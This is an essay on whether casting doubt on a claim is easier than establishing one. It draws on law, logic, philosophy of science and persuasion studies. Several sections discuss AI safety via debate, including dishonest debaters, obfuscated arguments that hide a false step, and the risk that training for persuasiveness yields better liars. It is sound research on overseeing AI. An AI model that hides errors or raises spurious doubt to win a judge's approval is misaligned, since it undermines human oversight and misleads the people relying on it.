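# Is It Easier to Cast Doubt on a Claim than to Establish One?

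## What does it mean to say that doubt is easier than proof?

In many arguments, one side has to convince an audience, while the other succeeds if the audience ends up unsure. This is roughly the situation of a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, or of a health agency and the critics of its vaccine. "Doubt is easier than proof" means that it takes less to make an audience unsure than to convince it. Lawyers and philosophers have long asked whether this is true. The question has also mattered to AI researchers since 2018, because one proposal for supervising advanced AI systems is to have two of them argue in front of a human judge.

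In an exchange from the COVID-19 pandemic, one person says that the vaccines lower the risk of dying from the disease. Another replies, "Half of the people who died were vaccinated."

That sentence may well be true, and it sounds damning, but answering it first requires the sizes of the two groups. Our World in Data's *How do death rates from COVID-19 differ between people who are vaccinated* (2021) gives the example of an imaginary place with 60 people, 50 of them vaccinated, where five people from each group die. The death rate is 10% among the vaccinated (5 of 50) and 50% among the unvaccinated (5 of 10), so the vaccinated die at a fifth of the rate of the unvaccinated even though they make up half of the dead.

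Invented numbers won't satisfy everyone, so the reply also needs real ones. The television station KGW reported an analysis of US deaths in August 2022, which found that 58% of the dead had received at least the first course of vaccine. Nearly 69% of the population had received it. Dividing each group's share of deaths by its share of the population gives a very rough comparison, in which the vaccinated died at a little over 60% of the rate of everyone else. That is lower, as expected, but still well above one fifth, as a critic could fairly point out.

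The reply therefore also has to account for age. Older people were more likely to get vaccinated, and much more likely to die of COVID-19 with or without a vaccine, so the crude figures make the vaccine look less effective than it was. A fair comparison looks at vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age. It also has to account for boosters, fading immunity and new variants. By contrast, an Instagram post found by the fact-checking site PolitiFact showed a headline about the trend with the caption "Looks like your experimental jab was pointless."

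The person defending the vaccines is the claimant, the side that has to establish a claim. The other person is the doubter, the side that succeeds if the audience stays unsure. An objection is any reason for not accepting a claim, sound or unsound, and the sentence about the dead is one. A refutation is an argument that shows a claim or an objection to be wrong, and here it took three paragraphs. This doubter was wrong, but many doubters are right. A doubter can also become a claimant by asserting that the jab was pointless, and a share of deaths on its own is far from enough to establish that.

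### Cost, goal and search

People who say that doubt is easier than proof tend to conflate three differences between doubting a claim and establishing it, and these do not all favour the same side.

In one sense, doubt is easier than proof because an objection is quicker to make than to answer. This complaint is best known as Brandolini's law, the quip that refuting nonsense takes far more energy than producing it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a small mathematical model in which the difference appears even though nobody lies. The world is a long list of features, and two debaters take turns revealing the true value of one feature to a judge, for a fixed number of turns. The dishonest debater reveals a feature that amounts to an unlikely problem with the true answer, and the judge's estimate drops to zero. The problem has a fix that seems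 just as unlikely but happens to be present. The honest debater can restore the estimate by revealing the fix, but that uses up a turn. In a harsher version, the fix consists of *k* separate features, so the honest debater needs *k* turns to answer a problem raised in one. If the debate ends before then, the judge is left with the wrong estimate.

The effort involved has little to do with whether someone is doubting a claim or asserting one. A bare assertion takes as little effort to make as a bare objection, and answering either one carefully takes the same effort.

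The doubter's goal, however, does take less work to reach. Kovařík and Carey's model includes a case of this as well. Suppose a claim is true only if ten features are all present, and each is as likely to be present as absent. The claimant has to reveal all ten, while the doubter only has to avoid revealing any. A claimant with only nine turns can show that nine features are present, and the judge will still give the claim a probability of one half, even though the doubter has raised no objection. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses if nothing is settled, and the doubter wins if the burden is on the claimant.

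Search concerns the effort of finding an error compared with the effort of hiding one, and finding it can be harder. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians acclaimed it, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. A rival proof by Peter Guthrie Tait, from 1880, also lasted eleven years. Neither man was trying to hide a mistake, and someone who chose where to put one would presumably keep it hidden for longer. Researchers on AI debate worry about such cases, which they call obfuscated arguments. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an honest opponent looking for the false step in such an argument can do no better than guess at random. This gives a claimant whose claim is false an advantage over the doubter.

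### One flaw is enough

The opposite intuition is just as strong. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an AI model on unsolved mathematical problems. The next day the company withdrew three of them because of one sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, so nobody had to answer the three papers line by line.

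If the premises of a deductive argument are true and every step is valid, the conclusion is true. An argument for a false conclusion must therefore contain at least one mistake for a critic to find. A sound argument contains none, so every objection to it is unsound and has an answer. A liar gains no logical protection from making an argument longer, since every added step must also hold. On this view, the doubter's modest goal, which looked like an unfair advantage in the vaccine exchange, makes criticism efficient because the critic needs to find only one mistake.

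Both intuitions are right about the cases that prompt them. The sentence about vaccinated deaths was an unsound objection that took a long time to answer, while the objection about the sign error was sound and had no answer. If doubters had a general advantage, it would help both sound and unsound objections. Doubt helps the truth only if sound objections are easier to make persuasively than unsound ones.

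Even a sound objection can leave an audience further from the truth. Heawood found a fatal flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem, but the theorem is true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with the help of a computer in 1976. A doubter only has to defeat the argument for a claim, which is different from showing that the claim is false. And while one flaw is enough to defeat a deductive proof, a case that rests on twenty weak clues can lose one and barely change.

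### How AI debate works

AI systems increasingly produce work that people cannot easily check, and AI debate is an attempt to use the one-flaw intuition to address this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a whole research project in quantitative social science. Even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the finished project directly.

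*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for such cases. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A human judge, who knows less than they do, reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the one who gave the most useful true information. One debater's win is the other's loss. The two can be copies of the same model, which keeps them evenly matched. The model learns from the judge's verdicts, which serve as its reward. After training, a user can ask for an answer without running the debate. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, whereas experimenters usually assign them opposite sides.

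The founding paper illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each objection and each answer takes one sentence, unlike in the vaccine exchange. The debaters also follow a single line of dispute until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, so they never list everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot assess a professional's move but can see who won the game that followed.

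The single line is informative only if a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. Competitive debating instead penalises speakers who leave an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues saw that the one-flaw rule is a problem when a claim rests on many pieces of weak evidence. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it.

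A counting example shows how a short exchange can expose a lie about something very large. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. There are four below 8 and two from 8 to 15, so to reach seven she must misstate at least one of these figures. Say she gives four and three. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split her three: one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the second group. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check without help. For the primes below a billion, about thirty splits would be enough. Irving and colleagues generalised the idea. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable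 amount of memory, however long it takes. They offered this as an analogy and did not promise that human judges would do as well. The example works only because Bob can tell which half is wrong.

To find out what the opponent adds, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one assigned answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study where judges answered questions about a story they had not read. In debate, two experts who had read the story defended rival answers and could reveal short quotations from it. In consultancy, one expert defended a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge could ask questions, but no opponent could contradict the expert. The lone expert got twice as much space as each debater, so judges received the same amount of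 text per round in both formats.

This is deliberately a worst case, since real AI assistants do not argue for the wrong answer on half of all questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a milder form in which the adviser does not have to defend a falsehood.

### The premise

The whole method depends on what Irving and colleagues labelled their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They gave some evidence for it, but said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

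This matters because debate is meant for questions where the judge can't check the answer independently, so training can reward only winning. If opponents can usually expose lies, honest answers earn more reward and the debaters become more honest. If good lies usually survive, the same training produces better liars, and nobody could tell from the judge's verdicts. Irving and colleagues admitted that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They rely on the opposing debater as a safeguard, which works only if that debater can refute lies.

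The premise requires the honest debater not only to find the error but also to explain it to a less knowledgeable judge before the turns run out. A lie can also take the form of an objection. If Alice knows that the passport will arrive, her remark about it is a lie that Bob has to refute, and if the refutation is as long as the one about vaccine deaths, he may lose even though his answer is better.

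The judge must also not let a debater win merely by raising doubt. Having each debater state an answer at the start removes part of the doubter's usual advantage, because both then have something to defend. But "nobody can tell" is sometimes the correct answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They also noted that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nothing can be known for certain.

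People who use AI systems for advice already face a version of this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. If the person then pastes the answer into a second model and asks what is wrong with it, they have set up a rough debate, with no turn limit and no penalty for a bad objection. Suppose the second model produces a fluent criticism, the first produces a fluent defence, and the person cannot follow the details of either. If models can find something plausible to say against any answer, the criticism is worth almost nothing, and a true answer will seem as doubtful as a false one. But if a strong model would nearly always find any real flaw and could show it to a layperson, an answer that survives the questioning deserves a good deal of trust.

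## When do logic and the burden of proof favour the doubter?

The damage one sound objection does depends on the argument's structure. In a conjunctive argument, every step must hold, so a doubter needs to find only one mistake, and each added step is another place to look for it. If such an argument has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right independently of the rest, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The argument therefore more likely than not contains a mistake.

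A disjunctive argument has several lines of support, any one of which would be enough. Suppose there are five independent lines, each with a 50% chance of holding up. The chance that all five fail is about 3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. A doubter who refutes one line lowers that chance only to 94%, and would have to refute four to lower it to 50%.

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock states both patterns as rules. An argument fails if any inference in it fails, but a conclusion stands as long as one argument for it does. Real cases often combine the two. For example, a claim supported by five independent arguments of 100 steps each could have a probability of about 90%, even if each argument is more likely than not to contain a mistake.

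The 37% is the chance that the argument contains no mistake, and the claim can be true even if the argument fails, as the four-color theorem was. It also matters whether the pieces of support, or the steps in an argument, are independent. Five newspaper reports that copy one press release provide only one piece of support, so one objection can undermine all five. With a long chain, dependence helps the claimant. If all 100 steps rely on the same instrument and go wrong only when it does, the whole chain can be as reliable as a single step.

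Some theorists cap an argument's strength at that of its weakest premise instead of multiplying probabilities. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, recommends this at least where nobody can put real probabilities on the premises. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, build the same cap into a debate system for AI models, where no claim can score higher than its weakest support. Under this rule, an argument with 100 steps, each rated at 99%, is still rated at 99%, so its length doesn't help the doubter.

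Courts face a version of this choice. If a plaintiff must prove two independent points and each is 60% probable, the probability that both are true is only 36%, which falls short of the civil standard of "more probable than not". Lawyers call this the conjunction paradox. Clermont's *Death of paradox* addresses it with fuzzy logic, in which a combined claim is as true as its least true part. This avoids multiplying the probabilities, but it also hides how small independent risks add up, and a critic of a long argument is looking for those risks. Researchers on AI debate have instead tried asking for stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in their sub-claims.

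### The standard of proof in odds

The doubter's task also depends on how probable the claim has to be before the audience accepts it. The arithmetic is easier with odds, and a probability of 97% is the same as odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

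Suppose the standard of proof is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If a claim stands at 97%, a doubter can push it below the standard with weak evidence, only about 1.7 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true (a likelihood ratio of just under 0.59). A claimant who starts from 50% needs evidence 19 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false to reach the same standard.

The comparison exaggerates the doubter's advantage, because the doubter starts with a claim just above the standard and the claimant starts with one far below it. After the claim has slipped to 94%, the claimant can bring it back up to the standard with a ratio of about 1.2. If the standard is 50%, a doubter starting from 97% needs a ratio of about 1/32, the reciprocal of the ratio needed to raise a claim from 50% to 97%. Evidence itself favours neither side here. The table shows how many times more probable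 the doubter's evidence must be if the claim is false than if it is true.

| The claim starts at | To reach a standard of 95% | To reach a standard of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.7 times | 32 times |
| 99% | 5.2 times | 99 times |
| 99.9% | 53 times | 999 times |

A high standard therefore helps doubters most against claims that only just meet it. If a claim is 99.9% likely to be true, doubters still have a lot of work to do to bring it below even a 95% standard.

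The standard of proof should depend on what happens if the audience is wrong. *In the space of reasonable doubt* (Vorms and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of rain. A small chance of rain is reason enough to carry a light umbrella, but someone deciding whether to haul heavy plants up to the roof to be watered may want to be much surer. By the same logic, an audience should accept a claim when its odds exceed the harm of wrongly accepting it divided by the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, jurors should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A standard of 95% would mean that a false conviction is 19 times as bad. Vorms and Hahn think that taking Blackstone so literally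 would be arbitrary, and they doubt that a probability threshold captures everything that makes a doubt reasonable.

Some legal philosophers go further and deny that a high probability is enough to hold a defendant liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes puzzles in which the statistics make liability very probable, but a verdict against the defendant still seems wrong. In a well-known example, nearly everyone at a rodeo got in without paying, and the organiser sues one spectator with that figure as the only evidence. The spectator can win without evidence of having paid, by pointing out that the figure is about the crowd rather than any particular person in it.

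### What twenty objections are worth

A long list of objections may be strong or weak evidence against a claim, depending on how the list was produced. A reviewer might, for example, report a serious error in 80% of faulty papers and, mistakenly, in 10% of sound ones. An error report from this reviewer is eight times as probable for a faulty paper as for a sound one, so it should lower the reader's confidence in the paper. A clean report should raise that confidence, because it is 4.5 times as probable for a sound paper as for a faulty one.

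If the objections come not from the reviewer but from an advocate who would produce twenty whether or not the claim were true, their number alone is no evidence against the claim. The likelihood ratio of "there are twenty objections" is exactly 1, so the odds that the claim is true don't change. One of the twenty may still be sound, and a reader who checks them may find it.

If a "fatal" objection is one that shows the claim to be false, a listener who is 97% sure of the claim can't consistently give a list of twenty objections more than a 3% chance of containing a fatal one. Before checking any of them, the listener has to spread that 3% over the whole list, however long it gets. This is easy to get wrong because the list looks like a disjunctive argument against the claim. A listener might give each objection perhaps a 5% chance of being fatal, treat the chances as independent, and conclude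 that the claim is probably false because there is a 64% chance that at least one objection is fatal.

An advocate's choice of objections can even support the claim under attack. If a capable critic with every reason to find a fatal flaw complains only about formatting, there probably wasn't much else to find. Walton gives a similar example, in which the FBI investigates Bob thoroughly and finds no evidence that he is a Soviet spy. If such an investigation would expose nine spies in ten and never incriminate an innocent person, finding nothing divides the odds that Bob is a spy by ten. Finding nothing in a careless investigation would be very weak evidence of his innocence.

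In all these cases the listener needs to know something about the person objecting. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that traditional accounts of good argument leave out the reliability of the source, whereas a probabilistic account can include it. In practice, the listener needs to ask what the critic would have said if the claim had been true.

### Premises, inferences and conclusions

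Objections also differ in what they attack. In Pollock's example, someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Pollock calls his testimony a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater because it is a reason not to rely on Herbert's testimony. It is no reason to think that all swans are white, or to doubt that Herbert said otherwise. Later argumentation theorists use "undermining" for an attack on a premise, such as evidence that Herbert never said it.

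The vaccine dispute includes all three kinds of objection. A claimant argues that vaccinated people in their seventies died of COVID-19 less often than unvaccinated people of the same age, and that the vaccine therefore protects them. A doubter who says the death records are wrong undermines a premise. One who accepts the records but says healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated undercuts the inference. One who cites a trial in which the vaccine made no difference rebuts the conclusion.

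Only the rebuttal commits the doubter to the opposite of the claim. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, illustrate this with Pollock's favourite example. An object that looks red is probably red, until one learns that a red light is shining on it. The light removes the reason for thinking the object is red without suggesting any other colour.

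That makes undercutting attractive to someone who only needs doubt, but undercutting objections can need support too. "Healthier people got vaccinated" and "the records are wrong" are both claims about the world, and whoever makes either should give some support for it. A doubter can avoid this by asking, "How do you know the records are right?" The question commits the doubter to nothing, but anyone could ask it about any records, true or false, so it should barely change the audience's confidence in the claim unless the claimant can't answer it.

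Pollock's theory helps both sides. A defeater can itself be defeated, so Simon's remark about Herbert restores the argument from white swans, and an objection that the claimant has fully answered no longer counts against the claim. Nobody can undercut a valid deductive step either, so the critic has to reject a premise or show that the step was invalid after all.

On the other hand, the doubter succeeds when the evidence on both sides is equally strong. If Jones says that it is raining and the equally reliable Smith says that it isn't, Pollock thinks that a listener in a windowless room should believe neither. Smith hasn't established that it is dry, but if he only wanted to cast doubt on Jones's claim, he would have succeeded. In Pollock's later systems, an objection weaker than its target fails outright. In the odds calculation, it would still lower the odds of the claim, which can be enough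 to bring a claim just above the standard below it.

### Popper's asymmetry and the Duhem-Quine reply

The best-known argument that refuting is easier than proving comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that scientists can refute universal laws but can't prove them. For example, one black swan contradicts the statement that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can verify.

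Logic favours the doubter when a claim is about all cases, but it favours the claimant when the claim is about some. One sighting of a black swan verifies the claim that some swans are black, and no finite number of white swans refutes it. Similarly, someone who claims that a vaccine has ever caused a particular side effect needs one well-documented case, while a doubter who wants to prove the claim false has to rule out every case.

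Even universal laws are harder to refute than the swan example suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To predict anything, scientists also need assumptions about their instruments, the starting conditions and what else might interfere. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but scientists can't tell which by logic alone. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in 1951, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis.

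In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. Mercury also departed from its predicted path, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but they never found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

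Other assumptions can do a lot to protect a hypothesis from a failed prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that a hypothesis starts at 99% and a separate assumption about the instruments at 90%, and that the result they jointly predict fails to appear. If that failure was equally probable whichever of them was false, the chance that the hypothesis is false rises from 1% to only about 9%, because the assumption about the instruments was always more likely to be wrong. An argument that depends on several claims is easy to fault because any of them could be false, but this can also make it hard to show that the fault lies in the claim the doubter cares about.

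Popper knew that a determined defender could save any theory in this way. He proposed that scientists should change an assumption only if the change makes the whole system easier to test. Proposing Neptune and Vulcan satisfied this rule, since astronomers could look for both planets with telescopes, but saying that Mercury moves oddly for reasons nobody can ever detect would break it. The rule restores much of the critic's power, but a stubborn claimant can ignore it without contradicting themselves, because it only prescribes how people should behave.

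### Who has to prove what

Which side loses when the audience is still unsure is a separate question. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) uses an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in a property, and B wants M to keep the money. M will invest only if persuaded that the property is profitable, so B wins if M stays unsure, and in principle B doesn't have to say anything. But staying silent is risky, because B can't tell how little it would take to persuade M.

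Walton and Macagno distinguish a dissent, in which only one side has a thesis to prove, from a dispute, in which the two sides have to prove opposite theses. They also separate the global burden of proof, which concerns the question that started the argument, from the local burdens that come with particular moves. Suppose A cites a town planner who expects property values to rise, and B replies that the planner is biased because he is A's brother-in-law. B still has nothing to prove about the property, but has to back up the claim about the planner if A challenges it.

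Walton's main answer to a doubter who never takes on a burden is that anyone who asserts something must prove it, and doubters assert more than they admit. Even their questions can contain assertions. Walton quotes a question in parliament about why the government is making "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks. A minister who replies that the government is doing its best leaves that description unchallenged, although the questioner should have to defend it.

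A doubter also takes on a burden by going from "you haven't proved it" to "it's false". In another of Walton's examples, a customer without a receipt sues a dry cleaner over a lost dress. The cleaner's books have no record of it, and the judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had the burden of proof. Her failure to meet that burden justifies the verdict, but it doesn't justify certainty that she never brought in the dress.

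Walton's theory also gives the doubter some encouragement. He endorses the nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately's warning that people who needlessly try to prove their own side are like soldiers who leave a strong fort and lose in the open field.

Walton and Macagno report that Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford object to applying the burden of proof to ordinary conversation, which they regard as a "hasty transference" of legal concepts. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold and a rule for cases that fall short. People who only want to know how probable something is need neither. In the odds example, a drop from 97% to 94% reverses the verdict under a 95% standard, but someone who doesn't have to reach a verdict becomes only three percentage points less sure. On this view, a doubter can't win by default when no verdict is needed. Walton and Macagno reply that everyday arguments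 also have an issue at stake, and that without one nobody could tell which remarks are relevant.

In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) accept an uneven burden of proof where people care more about avoiding one kind of mistake than about finding the truth. A handyman who borrows a ladder can reasonably refuse to climb it until someone shows that it is safe, and regulators make a similar choice when they decide whether to wait for proof of harm. When the aim is to find the truth, Dare and Kingsbury think that everyone owes reasons, including doubters. They make a few exceptions where an uneven burden brings out the truth, such as income tax, where taxpayers have to prove their income because they hold the records.

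Dare and Kingsbury's main example is stomach ulcers. Doctors in the early 1980s blamed excess acid and dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's evidence that a bacterium was responsible. A trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think defenders of the accepted view demanded far more evidence from their rivals than from themselves. They concede that caution about changing prescriptions was easier to justify than disbelief about the cause, because the old treatments were safe and worked fairly well, while antibiotics had side effects.

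Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, concludes that the obvious simple rules for placing the burden of proof all fail. He considers rules based on a claim's form, on how strongly people believe it and on the consequences of error. Form is a poor guide because two claims that deny each other can both be positive statements, such as "the vaccine works" and "the vaccine is useless".

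Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, think that much of the disagreement comes from using the term "burden of proof" for two obligations: having enough evidence for what one believes, and producing it in a discussion. They compare this evidence to a visa, which a visitor must always have but must show only when an official asks. Someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't normally have to give evidence, while someone who denies it can expect to be asked why. The duty to produce evidence can therefore fall on the doubter, even in a discussion that aims only at truth.

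The duty to have evidence is harder to escape, and it can apply to people who claim to take no side. Aijaz and colleagues point out that a person committed to neutrality holds the view that nobody should have a view on the matter, and needs grounds for it. Someone who has never looked into vaccines can say "I don't know" without evidence, but someone who has seen death rates broken down by age and still insists that nobody can tell whether the vaccines work has to explain what is wrong with the figures.

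## Do more arguments persuade regardless of their quality?

If an advocate would list twenty reasons for any position, true or false, the number of reasons is not evidence for the position. A long list may still impress people. Psychologists have tested whether it does since at least 1980, usually by giving some readers a few arguments for a proposal and others many. More recently, researchers have counted the factual claims AI systems make in political conversations and compared the counts with how much people changed their minds.

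Most of the psychological work draws on the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to explain conflicting results. Almost every factor studied earlier, including the speaker's expertise, made messages more persuasive in some experiments, made them less persuasive in others and had no effect in the rest. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argue that the outcome depends on elaboration, or how much a person thinks about the content of a message. Suppose the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. A listener who thinks about it a lot might recalculate their own taxes under the new rules and consult a tax lawyer. One who thinks about it less might back the plan because the Secretary seems trustworthy, or reject it because it raises taxes.

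Petty and Cacioppo call careful examination of the arguments the central route to persuasion. People take this route only if they are both motivated and able to, so a listener who cares a great deal about tax but can't follow a tax proposal won't take it. People who lack either the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route, where cues such as the speaker's reputation can change their opinion without their examining the arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and the same person can read one message closely and skim the next.

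Adding arguments can persuade both people who think about them and people who barely look. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons why a brand called Calboro is best. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar might read the list, and good information about tar might win them over. A teenager who doesn't smoke might barely look at it, but still think a little better of the brand because there seem to be so many reasons. This shortcut makes some sense, since nobody has time to examine every message, and a position with many arguments behind it may well be better supported than one with few.

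Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, apply the same reasoning to message length. A reader who takes length as a sign of strength should agree more with long messages than with short ones. Argument quality should hardly matter to this reader, because noticing it takes careful reading.

The model also predicts that opinions formed by the central route last longer, guide behaviour more and resist counterarguments better. A long list of arguments that nobody reads can win support, but if this prediction is right, that support should be easy to lose once an opponent replies.

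### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo tested the idea in 1984. According to *Petty Cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), a Japanese summary of the experiment, 168 students read a message supporting a new exam that students at their university would have to pass to graduate. Some learned that the exam would start the following year, so it might affect them, and others that it would start in ten years. The message contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. This made eight combinations, with an average of 21 students in each. The students then rated the exam on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and listed their thoughts.

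Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, quote a strong argument and a weak one. The strong argument was that the National Accrediting Board of Higher Education would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exam. The weak one was that requiring the exam of graduate students but not undergraduates is like racial discrimination.

When the exam was ten years away, nine arguments persuaded more than three, whether they were strong or weak. When it was a year away, the effect of adding arguments depended on their quality. The table is based on a summary from the Rotman School of Management.

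| Start of the exam | Nine strong arguments instead of three | Nine weak arguments instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| In ten years | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Next year | More persuasive | Less persuasive |

Weaver and colleagues also compare the two kinds of list. Students with nothing at stake found nine weak arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, while students who might have to sit the exam found the three strong ones more persuasive. On this evidence, having more arguments persuades regardless of their quality only when the audience has little reason to think about them. Each additional weak argument presumably gave students who might face the exam something else to disagree with.

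Other experiments fit this picture only partly. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave readers either six arguments or two, from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Readers who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, regardless of the communicator's likability. Readers who expected to discuss something else responded to likability but not to the number of arguments. Both experiments suggest that uninvolved people rely on cues, but their results differ on whether the number of arguments is one of them. People may go by the number only when nothing more striking, such as an obnoxious author, catches their attention.

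*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) reports a closer replication, again with three or nine arguments. To make sure that some students cared about the issue, the experimenters let them vote on the questions in their own final exam. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, and their number had no significant effect on either these students or those who were supposed to be indifferent. One suggested explanation is that the mention of a final exam made both groups read carefully. That is plausible, but it also shows how hard it is to predict which audiences will be swayed by the number of arguments.

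*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, describes earlier results on personal relevance as somewhat unstable. Its first experiment confirmed that the difference between strong and weak arguments matters more to people with something at stake, but only among those who said they knew little about the topic. The second experiment reproduced this result.

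A long list of arguments also affects what readers think of its author. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports several experiments in which giving many arguments made the source seem more expert, which helped persuasion, but also more intent on persuading, which hurt it. The two effects largely cancelled out, leaving little or no overall benefit. If this is typical, the advantage of a long list depends on whether the audience sees its author as an expert or as someone trying to persuade them.

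All of these experiments used arguments in favor of a position, and none of them varied the number of objections to a claim that people already accepted. Objections may well work the same way, so that a dozen weak ones would sway a distracted audience and irritate an attentive one, but that is an extrapolation.

### How weak arguments dilute strong ones

The students in the 1984 experiment read lists of either all strong or all weak arguments, but most real lists mix the two. Petty and Cacioppo tested a mixed list in a pilot study, and Friedrich and colleagues tested another in 1996. Weaver and colleagues report that this research found three strong arguments are sometimes more persuasive alone than with three weak ones added.

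One possible reason is that a terrible argument discredits whoever makes it. A student who reads the comparison with racial discrimination may then wonder whether the author is right about the accrediting board. Weaver and colleagues tested whether the dilution also happens with arguments that are only mild, such as the point that people who quit smoking have better-smelling clothes. They compared real lists of ten reasons from public campaigns with shortened versions that kept only the strongest two or three.

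| Campaign and readers | Question, answered from 1 to 7 | Strongest reasons only | All ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking, 34 smokers | How inclined are you to quit? | 5.36 | 3.90 |
| Voting, 107 students | How likely are you to vote? | 6.25 | 5.54 |
| Exercise, students who enjoy thinking | How likely are you to exercise? | 4.99 | 3.66 |
| Exercise, students who don't | How likely are you to exercise? | 4.21 | 4.62 |

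The smoking list came from the US National Institutes of Health, so the shortened version outperformed a list made by professionals. Weaver and colleagues then asked another 34 people which version they would use in a campaign, and 88% chose the one with all ten reasons.

Their explanation is that people who present information add up its parts, while people who receive it take something closer to an average. In earlier work, they found that people rated a scholarship of $1,750 plus $15 for books as less generous than a scholarship of $1,750 alone. A reader who averages will rate a case lower for every argument that is weaker than the rest, even if that argument is true and relevant.

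Averaging the strength of reasons is a mistake. Better-smelling clothes are a small reason to quit smoking, so mentioning them shouldn't weaken the case for quitting. But the reader might have an excuse, because the weak reasons show that the writer had run out of strong ones. Someone who sees only the two most serious reasons can imagine eight more like them.

These were small studies. Only 34 smokers took part in the first, about 5% of the invited students answered the exercise survey, and several differences only just reached statistical significance. The exercise results do fit the elaboration likelihood model. The long list did worse than the short one among students who enjoy thinking and slightly better among the others, though the second difference could easily be due to chance.

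An advocate with one excellent objection and nine petty ones has to guess how closely the judge will read before deciding whether to use them all. If the judge reads closely, the petty objections may hurt the case more than they help it. This gives some protection against padding, but only if the judge can recognize which objections are petty.

### What counted as a strong argument

Petty and Cacioppo tested their arguments on people beforehand, and classed them as strong if they prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if they prompted mostly unfavourable ones. So it is almost true by definition that careful readers find strong arguments more persuasive.

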